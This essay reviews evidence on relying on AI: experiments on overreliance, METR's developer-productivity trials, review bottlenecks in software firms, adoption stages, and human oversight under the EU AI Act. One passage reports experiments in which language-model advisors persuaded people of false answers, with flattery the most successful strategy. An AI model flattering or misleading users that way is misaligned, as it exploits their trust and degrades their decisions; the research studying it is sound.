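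Most of these experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the person and the AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two alone, but the gain, based on only 34 results, could not be distinguished from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the AI and others to the person in advance. Their results were positive but too few to support a conclusion.

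The experiments are old, and few involved anything like a current chatbot. But the split matters more as models improve, because the AI will be better alone at more tasks. In a 2026 clinical trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but the combination was not reliably better than the AI alone. The tool view depends on people recognising the AI's mistakes, which they seem to do worst where the AI is most useful to them.

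### How people respond to wrong answers

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to use it. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. On a business problem selected because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it.

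Newer models might solve that problem easily, so the trial is weak evidence of what AI can do in 2026. It is better evidence of how people respond to AI output, since many well-paid professionals accepted a plausible wrong answer to the kind of problem they work on for a living. In its summary of the trial, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns managers not to mistake polished output for sound reasoning.

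More recent experiments deliberately vary the accuracy of the advice. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people a test in which each question had a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult an AI assistant that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accurate advice improved their scores, while faulty advice pushed them below those of people who had no AI. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) contrasts it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over a limited job, such as checking spelling, but still uses her own judgement.

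*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience which assistants to trust. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In most of the experiments, the advisor was a language model that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. During the early conversations, some participants had an advisor that was always right, and others had one that was always wrong.

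Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed assistants with a good record 67% of the time and those with a bad record 21%. Without this feedback, participants followed the consistently wrong assistants 48% of the time and the consistently right ones 38%. Even participants who received feedback were not fully protected. The first experiment, which used GPT-4.5, ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. After four wrong answers in a row from their assistant, 61% still switched to its view, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers would have expected by chance.

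The quality of the argument didn't help people much either. In the first experiment, assistants arguing for a false answer at the end succeeded 82% of the time, and those arguing for a true one succeeded 76% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Arguing for the true answer was an advantage only when people were already very confident of their position. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, which makes the sycophancy of ordinary chatbots more worrying.

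These were artificial conditions. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to defend a wrong answer, and the researchers had told participants not to look anything up. The first two experiments used psychology students, and conversations in the first lasted little more than a minute on average. So the results show how people fare when they can check an answer only by talking to the chatbot. Many users put themselves in this position when they ask a chatbot about something they don't know and don't check the answer elsewhere.

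Faulty AI advice may also discourage people from admitting ignorance, even when researchers reward them for accuracy (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). But people can also trust AI too little. In the quiz competition described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI models more often failed to adopt a correct AI answer (3.9%) than dropped their own correct answer for a wrong one from the AI (1.7%). This may be because quiz players can usually tell whether they know an answer. General advice to trust AI less would have made these teams perform worse.

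### When AI saves time

Checking takes time, and a user who checks everything thoroughly may be better off doing the work herself. AI saves time when:

time to ask + time to check + (chance of an error × time to repair it) < time to do the task oneself

Suppose an analyst needs a script to combine twelve monthly spreadsheets, and writing it herself would take an hour. Asking an AI for it takes 5 minutes, and checking the result takes 15 because she already knows what the yearly totals should be. There is a 30% chance that the script is wrong, and fixing it would take 50 minutes. The expected time with the AI is 5 + 15 + 0.3 × 50 = 35 minutes, so she saves 25 minutes on average.

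Now suppose she wants to change one calculation in a large program that her department has used for years, which would also take her an hour by herself. She has to read the AI's change line by line and think about what else it might affect, which takes 40 minutes, and the chance of an error is 50%. The expected time is 5 + 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 minutes, so she would be quicker without the AI. Most of the difference between the two tasks comes from checking. The script would save time even if the AI got it wrong three times in four, but the change to the old program would save time only if the chance of an error were below 30%.

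The test assumes that checking finds every error. If the analyst's 15-minute check catches only 40% of the faulty scripts, she does fewer repairs and her expected time falls to 26 minutes, but 18% of her scripts go out with a mistake. Poor checking makes AI look faster than it is, because the 26 minutes doesn't include the time other people later spend dealing with those mistakes.

The best evidence on how AI affects the time work takes comes from software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When allowed,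 they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI, and two Claude models that were among the best at the time.

The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast a reduction of nearly 40%.

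The screen recordings and interviews fit the time test quite well. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They also knew their projects so well that doing the work themselves was quick, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. They could choose when to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, but on average they misjudged when it would help, even though they predicted fairly well which tasks would take long.

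Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from such large and mature projects, and studies in other settings have found different results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. An engineer new to a task has more to gain from AI than one who has worked on the code for years.

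In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, many of them agents. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect (the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers the data unreliable and the true saving probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time.

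Self-reported gains are much higher than measured ones. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. Many developers probably save time with AI now, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. Even if employees save time, their firm may not get more done.

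### Norms for individual use

The evidence on wrong answers and the time test both suggest that users should *choose tasks whose results they can check*. The best tasks take a long time to do but little time to check, such as writing a formula that must reproduce a known total. The arithmetic behind this advice is sound, but the experimental support is indirect because none of the trials above assigned some users to checkable tasks and others to uncheckable ones.

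The evidence is less clear on whether people should use AI for things they know well. Vaccaro's results suggest they should, because knowledgeable people were better at overruling the AI, but METR's first trial suggests otherwise, because people who knew their work well had the least time to save. One solution is a check that does not depend on the user's expertise. For example, a programmer can run automatic tests on code in a language she hardly knows, and a traveller can look up a train on the railway's website.

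This is also why users should *check against an independent source*, one that would not go wrong for the same reason as the AI. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and a reference book is wrong on 5% of the same questions for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong only 0.5% of the time. A second chatbot trained on similar data is a weaker check. If it repeats 60% of the first one's errors, the two will agree on a wrong answer 6% of the time. Asking the same chatbot to justify its answer is weaker still, given how well assistants argued for false answers.

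The experiments by Jones and colleagues support this norm, since people learned whom to trust only when the correct answer came from outside the conversation. They do not show how well an imperfect source would work. The quiz competition suggests that agreement can mislead. When one of two AI teammates confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team's rate of neglecting correct AI answers rose to 64.5%. Independent checks sometimes take very little effort. Lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented could have searched for the case names in a legal database.

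Users can make checking easier by asking for output in checkable form. An analyst can ask for the spreadsheet formula as well as the number, and a student can ask for the page where a historian makes a claim. The evidence here is mixed. In Vaccaro's meta-analysis, explanations and confidence statements from the AI made no significant difference. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, confidence was nearly useless for deciding who was right when people and AI disagreed, but explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Explanations probably help much more when they point readers to something they can check themselves than when they only sound reasonable.

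Thinking before accepting an AI's answer has more direct support. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick acceptance, can reduce overreliance. One example is making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so companies competing for users may be reluctant to add them. A user can do much the same without special software by writing down her own estimate first, though this takes time and makes little sense for a task she could not attempt alone.

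Users should also *check more when a mistake would do more harm*. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes, worth £10, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and the check catches 40% of the errors. Each check then has a 4% chance of preventing a mistake, so it pays for itself if a mistake would cost more than £250. By this estimate, a 15-minute check is worthwhile for a tax return but not for a birthday invitation. Many professionals already think this way. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) surveyed software engineers, and most said they would not put AI-written code into live systems without human review. A smaller group said they would skip review only for noncritical tasks. These answers are self-reported and don't show whether the engineers' reviews catch errors.

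That calculation depends on the AI's error rate, which users seldom know and, as the METR trial suggests, may badly misjudge. They can estimate it by keeping a record of checks. A translator might pick one in every ten of a chatbot's translations at random, check it thoroughly and record the result. If she finds no mistakes in 30 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%, because a standard rule of thumb in statistics puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of checks. If she finds none in 300, the limit falls to 1%. Such a record supplies the feedback that participants needed to learn whom to trust, though no trial described here tested whether users who keep one rely on AI more appropriately. The translator also has to start a new record when the developer changes the model, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025.

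## From individual time savings to organisational gains

Employees who use AI for tasks they can check, and who review the results carefully, may save hours every week without their employer getting more done. Suppose an AI lets an insurer's claims staff draft a letter in 20 minutes instead of an hour. If the letter then waits a week for a manager's signature, customers will hardly notice the difference.

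### The bottleneck formula

How much AI speeds up a whole job depends on how much of the job it affects. Say the job takes one unit of time, AI makes a share *s* of it *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The job then takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, so:

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes 30% of the work three times faster, the job takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.25. Even an AI that did its part instantly would only raise the speed-up to 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

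Outsiders easily overestimate *s*. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, cites a 2019 summary of earlier studies in which software developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code. Those two extremes give very different results:

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 3 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Coding instant |
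|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 61% | 1.69 | 2.22 | 2.56 |

The essay compares software development to a sandwich. People decide what to build, someone writes the code, and people then test the result, deliver it and take responsibility for it. AI has shortened the coding step in the middle, but people still need time to decide what to build, to verify the result, and to understand the system well enough to do either.

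The formula assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before, which is often optimistic. Suppose that review makes up 20% of the job, and that AI output takes 50% longer to review because nobody on the team wrote it. The job then takes 90% of its original time, and the speed-up falls from 1.25 to 1.11. If review time doubled, the gain would disappear.

Faster work also doesn't guarantee a better result for the firm or its customers. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many motions, each has to answer twice as many, and the clients may pay as much as before. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) identify this escalation as one of three bottlenecks in legal services. Another is the law on who may practise, which can keep consumers from using AI for legal help at all.

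### Evidence from software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for such bottlenecks in the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. But they saved only 2.8 times as many sets of changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users can install.

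From this pattern they estimated the "elasticity of substitution" between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, each release needs code and human effort in fixed proportions, as the bottleneck formula assumes. At 1 or above, enough extra code could in principle make up for any shortage of human effort. The estimate is much closer to zero.

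Part of the drop may come from the measures themselves. AI can pad a program with needless lines, and a team that publishes on the first of every month will not release more often, however much it adds to each release. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, although their activity had not been rising faster beforehand than that of the developers they were matched with. But data from four app marketplaces suggest that the drop is at least partly real. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users have not found them yet.

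In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, along with the logs of their AI tools.

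The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI, and it grew with use. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and two stricter methods gave much smaller estimates that were not clearly different from zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

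The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This is consistent with METR's first trial, in which developers on mature projects were slower with AI.

Review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The company got around the formula's limit by increasing *s*, giving AI part of the checking as well as the writing.

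This is a problem for the sandwich argument that people will keep the top and bottom layers because somebody has to answer for the product. The essay treats poorly supervised agents as newsworthy exceptions. Yet at one well-resourced company, about a third of changes ended up with no human review, and the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. Managers who want more output can remove human review if it becomes a bottleneck.

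We don't know whether this harmed the quality of the company's software. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. They also regard the company as close to a best case, since it paid for AI without limits on use. Monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, much faster than output.

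### Evidence on profits

Surveys cover more industries but rely on what people say about their own firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. At companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

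Of all respondents, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's profit before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025. The share reporting a large benefit, at least 5% of profit, also stayed at about 6%, which suggests that the flat overall share wasn't hiding growing gains at firms already benefiting.

The productivity and profit figures are both self-reported, and METR's first trial showed how wrong people can be about their own productivity. Employees also have little basis for judging how much of their company's profit comes from AI. The survey is therefore weak evidence of the size of the gains, but it is consistent with the software studies, which rely on records of actual work.

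### Four stages of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path into four stages to explain the gap between what AI can do and what it changes. The table follows Narayanan's talk for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
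| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials of whether people work better with it | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Services tailored closely to each person | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A method can look good in tests and fail as a product. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness.

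People may also ignore a good product they already have. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Adaptation can take even longer because it requires many people to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

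Slow adoption in turn holds back products, because developers learn from use. Self-driving cars needed experience on real roads to improve, but at each stage their makers could expand driving only as far as safety allowed, and the process took more than two decades.

### The electrification of factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison here comes from the economic historian Paul David. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. They gained little, and for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in the productivity statistics.

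The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line. They also had to reorganise the work, give workers more autonomy, and hire and train people differently. On this account, a company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged approval process repeats the early factory owners' mistake.

But adopting AI doesn't require rebuilding a factory. A company can switch thousands of employees to a new model overnight, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made adoption slightly faster. AI can also help redesign the work, which electric motors couldn't do. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. However, AI is changing faster than electric motors did, so a firm that redesigned its work around chatbots in 2024 may have to redesign it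 again for agents.

People also appear to have taken up AI faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and that most people used AI only occasionally. In August 2024, AI use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

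That was a good reply in 2024, but it is weaker for coding agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, use became intensive in little more than a year, as the share of pull requests labelled as written by AI rose from almost none to about 90%. One enthusiastic software company can't represent the economy, but it shows that a firm can change its working habits much faster than the factory owners did. David's history gives good reason to expect that firms must reorganise before they gain much from AI, but little basis for predicting that this will take 40 years.

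### What a software firm has to change

Nearly three-quarters of respondents who credited AI with large profits said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. This does not show that the redesign caused the profits, because only 92 people were in the first group and a profitable company can more easily afford a redesign. Still, the bottleneck formula also supports redesigning workflows, starting with the step that holds up the work, which may not be the one AI is best at.

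A software team, for example, could spend more time describing what to build. If an agent can write a feature in an hour, misunderstandings about what the customer wanted account for a larger share of the total effort. The team can also write the tests before the agent starts, and ask for several small changes instead of one large one so a reviewer can understand each one.

*Teams need to set aside time for review.* Suppose ten developers each submit 20 changes a month, and each change takes half an hour to review. The team needs 100 hours a month for review and has 120. If AI doubles the number of changes, the team will need 200 hours, and the backlog will grow by 160 changes a month. The team can free more people for review, submit fewer changes, or let some changes through without human review. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes don't need a human, setting targets for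 how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and keeping track of the code that nobody has looked at. For instance, a correction to a help page might go through after automatic tests, while a change to the payment system waits for someone who knows that system well.

Without such a plan, review tends to shrink unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very prolific people may account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership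 of the code got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work by humans alone.

*Employees need to know which tools and data they may use.* The same study found that guidelines for AI agents were still scarce in these projects. A useful rule is specific enough for employees to apply without asking a lawyer. For example, a firm might allow its source code in one assistant whose contract forbids the supplier from training on that code, and ban customer records and passwords from every chatbot. The firm should also provide an approved tool that is good enough for the job. Otherwise, employees may turn to their personal accounts, where the firm can't see what they share.

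Firms need someone to collect reports of AI failures. If a coding assistant keeps inventing the same nonexistent function, twenty developers may each waste an afternoon on it unless the first has somewhere to report it. A report needs little more than the tool and its version, the task, what went wrong and how the person noticed. Firms can also build a record of a model's reliability faster than individuals can. A lone translator could take months to do 300 random checks, but fifty employees doing similar work with the same model need to do only six each. The firm can then review output less where the record is good and more where it is bad, but only if employees can report mistakes they nearly missed without being punished.

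## What human oversight requires

*Human oversight* is any arrangement that lets people notice, stop or correct what an AI system does. A firm designs oversight when it decides which AI output its employees will check and which can go out unread. These arrangements range from ones that catch most errors to ones in which a person does little more than sign off.

### Approval, monitoring and audit

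Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide applications for housing benefit. A caseworker could read every decision before it goes out and release only those she approves, which is called having a *human in the loop*. Alternatively, the system could send out decisions by itself while the caseworker watches figures such as the daily share of refusals and can halt the system or reverse a decision. Or a team could check a sample of old decisions against the rules every three months and recommend changes.

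Only approval can stop a wrong refusal before it reaches the applicant, but it takes the most staff time. Monitoring works well for sudden changes, such as refusals doubling overnight after a software update, but the day's figures won't reveal that the system misread one applicant's rent. An audit can uncover patterns that nobody could see in a single case, such as a higher refusal rate for self-employed people than for employees with the same income. But a family wrongly refused in January may have lost its home by the time the auditors open the file in April.

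People often say "human in the loop" when they mean oversight in general, but Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call it "one particular oversight model, and an extreme one". They expect that in most settings, having a person approve everything would remove much of the benefit of automation, so the person would end up approving without really checking, or a less safe competitor would win the business. Something similar happened at the software company that doubled its output, where people reviewed a smaller share of changes as the number of changes grew.

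### What an overseer needs

Overseers need information, time, competence, the authority to overrule the system, and a reason to use that authority. Oversight can fail if any of these is missing.

The caseworker needs the applicant's payslips, and enough time to read them, so that she can check the system's verdict against evidence from outside the system. Developers often add an explanation of the verdict, but this may not help. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's advice more, even when it was wrong.

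Competence includes knowing roughly how often the system is wrong. According to research that Green cites, police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. The officers could reject a match, but they overestimated the system too much to judge well when to do so.

Authority means that the caseworker can overrule the system without first persuading a manager who wants the backlog cleared. Some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system the quicker choice. Even with authority, she may have no incentive to use it. If the city judges caseworkers by how many files they close, one who spends forty minutes proving the system wrong will fall behind colleagues who click "approve".

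Lawmakers have paid more attention to some of these needs than to others. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction that an agency can get around by having an employee click a button. Another 14 emphasise human discretion. The remaining seven demand "meaningful" oversight. They do not define it precisely, but suggest that overseers must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. These criteria do not include time or incentives.

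Real authority doesn't guarantee better decisions either. American judges can, and often do, overrule programs that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently overrule the program to detain people it would have released, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges may sometimes have information the program lacks, but that is unlikely to explain the racial gap.

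### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes several of these conditions legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help decide who receives public benefits.

Article 14 deals with the design of the system and mainly binds the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, either by building in the necessary measures or by specifying measures for the deployer to take. The overseers must be able to:

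- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second check will help less than it seems to if both people overestimate the system, as the London officers did.

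Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities.

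The two articles cover information, competence and authority fairly well. They address time only indirectly, through the duty to support overseers, and neither mentions giving overseers a reason to disagree. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or requires anyone to measure how many they do catch. A city could appoint a trained caseworker with full authority, give her half a minute per file, and argue that it had complied.

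Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

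### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a conscientious deployer may find it hard to give overseers the competence they need, because automation tends to erode it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him, but leave him the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

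Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching screens may have become a beginner again. The operator also needs to know what state the plant is in. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time for that. The job is also harder than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong.

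Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

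The last problem Bainbridge raises is that the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and now expects the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. She calls this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

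Not all of this applies to office work. The caseworker doesn't have to stabilise anything within seconds, and with an error rate of 2% she has far more to find than an operator at a plant where nothing goes wrong for months. Bainbridge herself thought that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The task is also possible for an overseer who has an independent source to check against, such as the applicant's payslips.

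Bainbridge's point about practice applies almost unchanged to offices. If the AI handles all the simple applications, caseworkers get only the strange and disputed ones, and new colleagues never learn on simple ones. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. She suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

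### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

Green concludes from the evidence on human performance that rules requiring oversight can do harm. If people can't reliably correct an algorithm, a rule that permits it with human oversight gives officials and the public a false sense of security. The rule makes a flawed system acceptable without fixing it and shifts responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

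His main example is a case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in the program but still allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that must not change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to use at all.

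He wants agencies to bear the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and show by experiment that people can oversee it and make better decisions with it than without it. The agency would run these tests first with laypeople and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm, and keep monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would also have to approve its use. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, in which departments must explain what they want to use and the City Council votes on it.

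The best reply is that this evidence counts against approving decisions one by one, and much less against monitoring or audit. Green uses "oversight" only for a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular decision. His own proposal is also human oversight in the broader sense, since people would examine the system and could stop its use. Even case by case, the results vary. One evaluation he cites found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

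Whether oversight rules do harm also depends on what agencies would do without them. If a city would buy the system anyway, the rule at least gives applicants a person who can reverse a decision. The rule does harm if it leads a city to buy a bad system it would otherwise have rejected. Green documents officials who defend algorithms by pointing to oversight, but he doesn't measure how many would have given up the algorithms without that defense.

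This reply narrows his argument but doesn't defeat it. His objection still applies to any law that requires an overseer but no evidence that the overseer catches errors, including Articles 14 and 26 taken by themselves. There are also harms that no overseer can prevent. If a city should not be tracking its residents' faces, checking each match carefully doesn't justify the tracking.

### One reviewer and 1,000 decisions

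How many errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on how the deployer uses her time. Suppose the benefits system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 2% of them wrong, and the city has one reviewer who works eight hours. If she reviews every decision, she has 28.8 seconds for each. At that speed she might catch 30% of the 20 errors, which leaves 14.

Now suppose the city ranks the decisions by risk and she reviews only the riskiest 100. She has almost five minutes for each. If these 100 decisions contain 70% of the errors, and she catches 80% of those, about 9 of the day's errors remain.

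Reviewers also overrule correct decisions. The last two rows of the table assume that the reviewer overrules 1% of the correct decisions she looks at.

| | Review all 1,000 | Review the riskiest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 28.8 seconds | 4.8 minutes |
| Errors among the decisions reviewed | 20 | 14 |
| Errors caught | 6 | 11.2 |
| Errors remaining | 14 | 8.8 |
| New errors from wrong overrides | 9.8 | 0.9 |
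| Total errors | 23.8 | 9.7 |

A reviewer who checks every decision leaves the city with more errors, including her own wrong overrides, than the 20 it would have had without her. Reviewing fewer decisions more carefully halves the number of errors.

The catch rates are invented, and the advantage of reviewing only the riskiest 100 decisions depends on how well the decisions are ranked. If she catches 80% of the errors she sees, those 100 must contain at least 38% of all errors for her to catch more than she would by reviewing everything (leaving aside correct decisions she wrongly overrides). If the ranking were no better than chance, the 100 would contain two errors, and more than 18 would remain uncorrected. The system's own confidence may be a poor guide to risk, so the city could also check for missing documents, unusual households and large sums when choosing which decisions she reviews.

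She should also check some decisions ranked as safe, since otherwise nobody will find out if the ranking stops working. If she uses ten of her 100 daily checks on a random sample of these, she will have checked 300 after 30 working days. With the numbers above, she should find one or two errors. If she finds ten, the ranking is missing far more errors than the city assumed.

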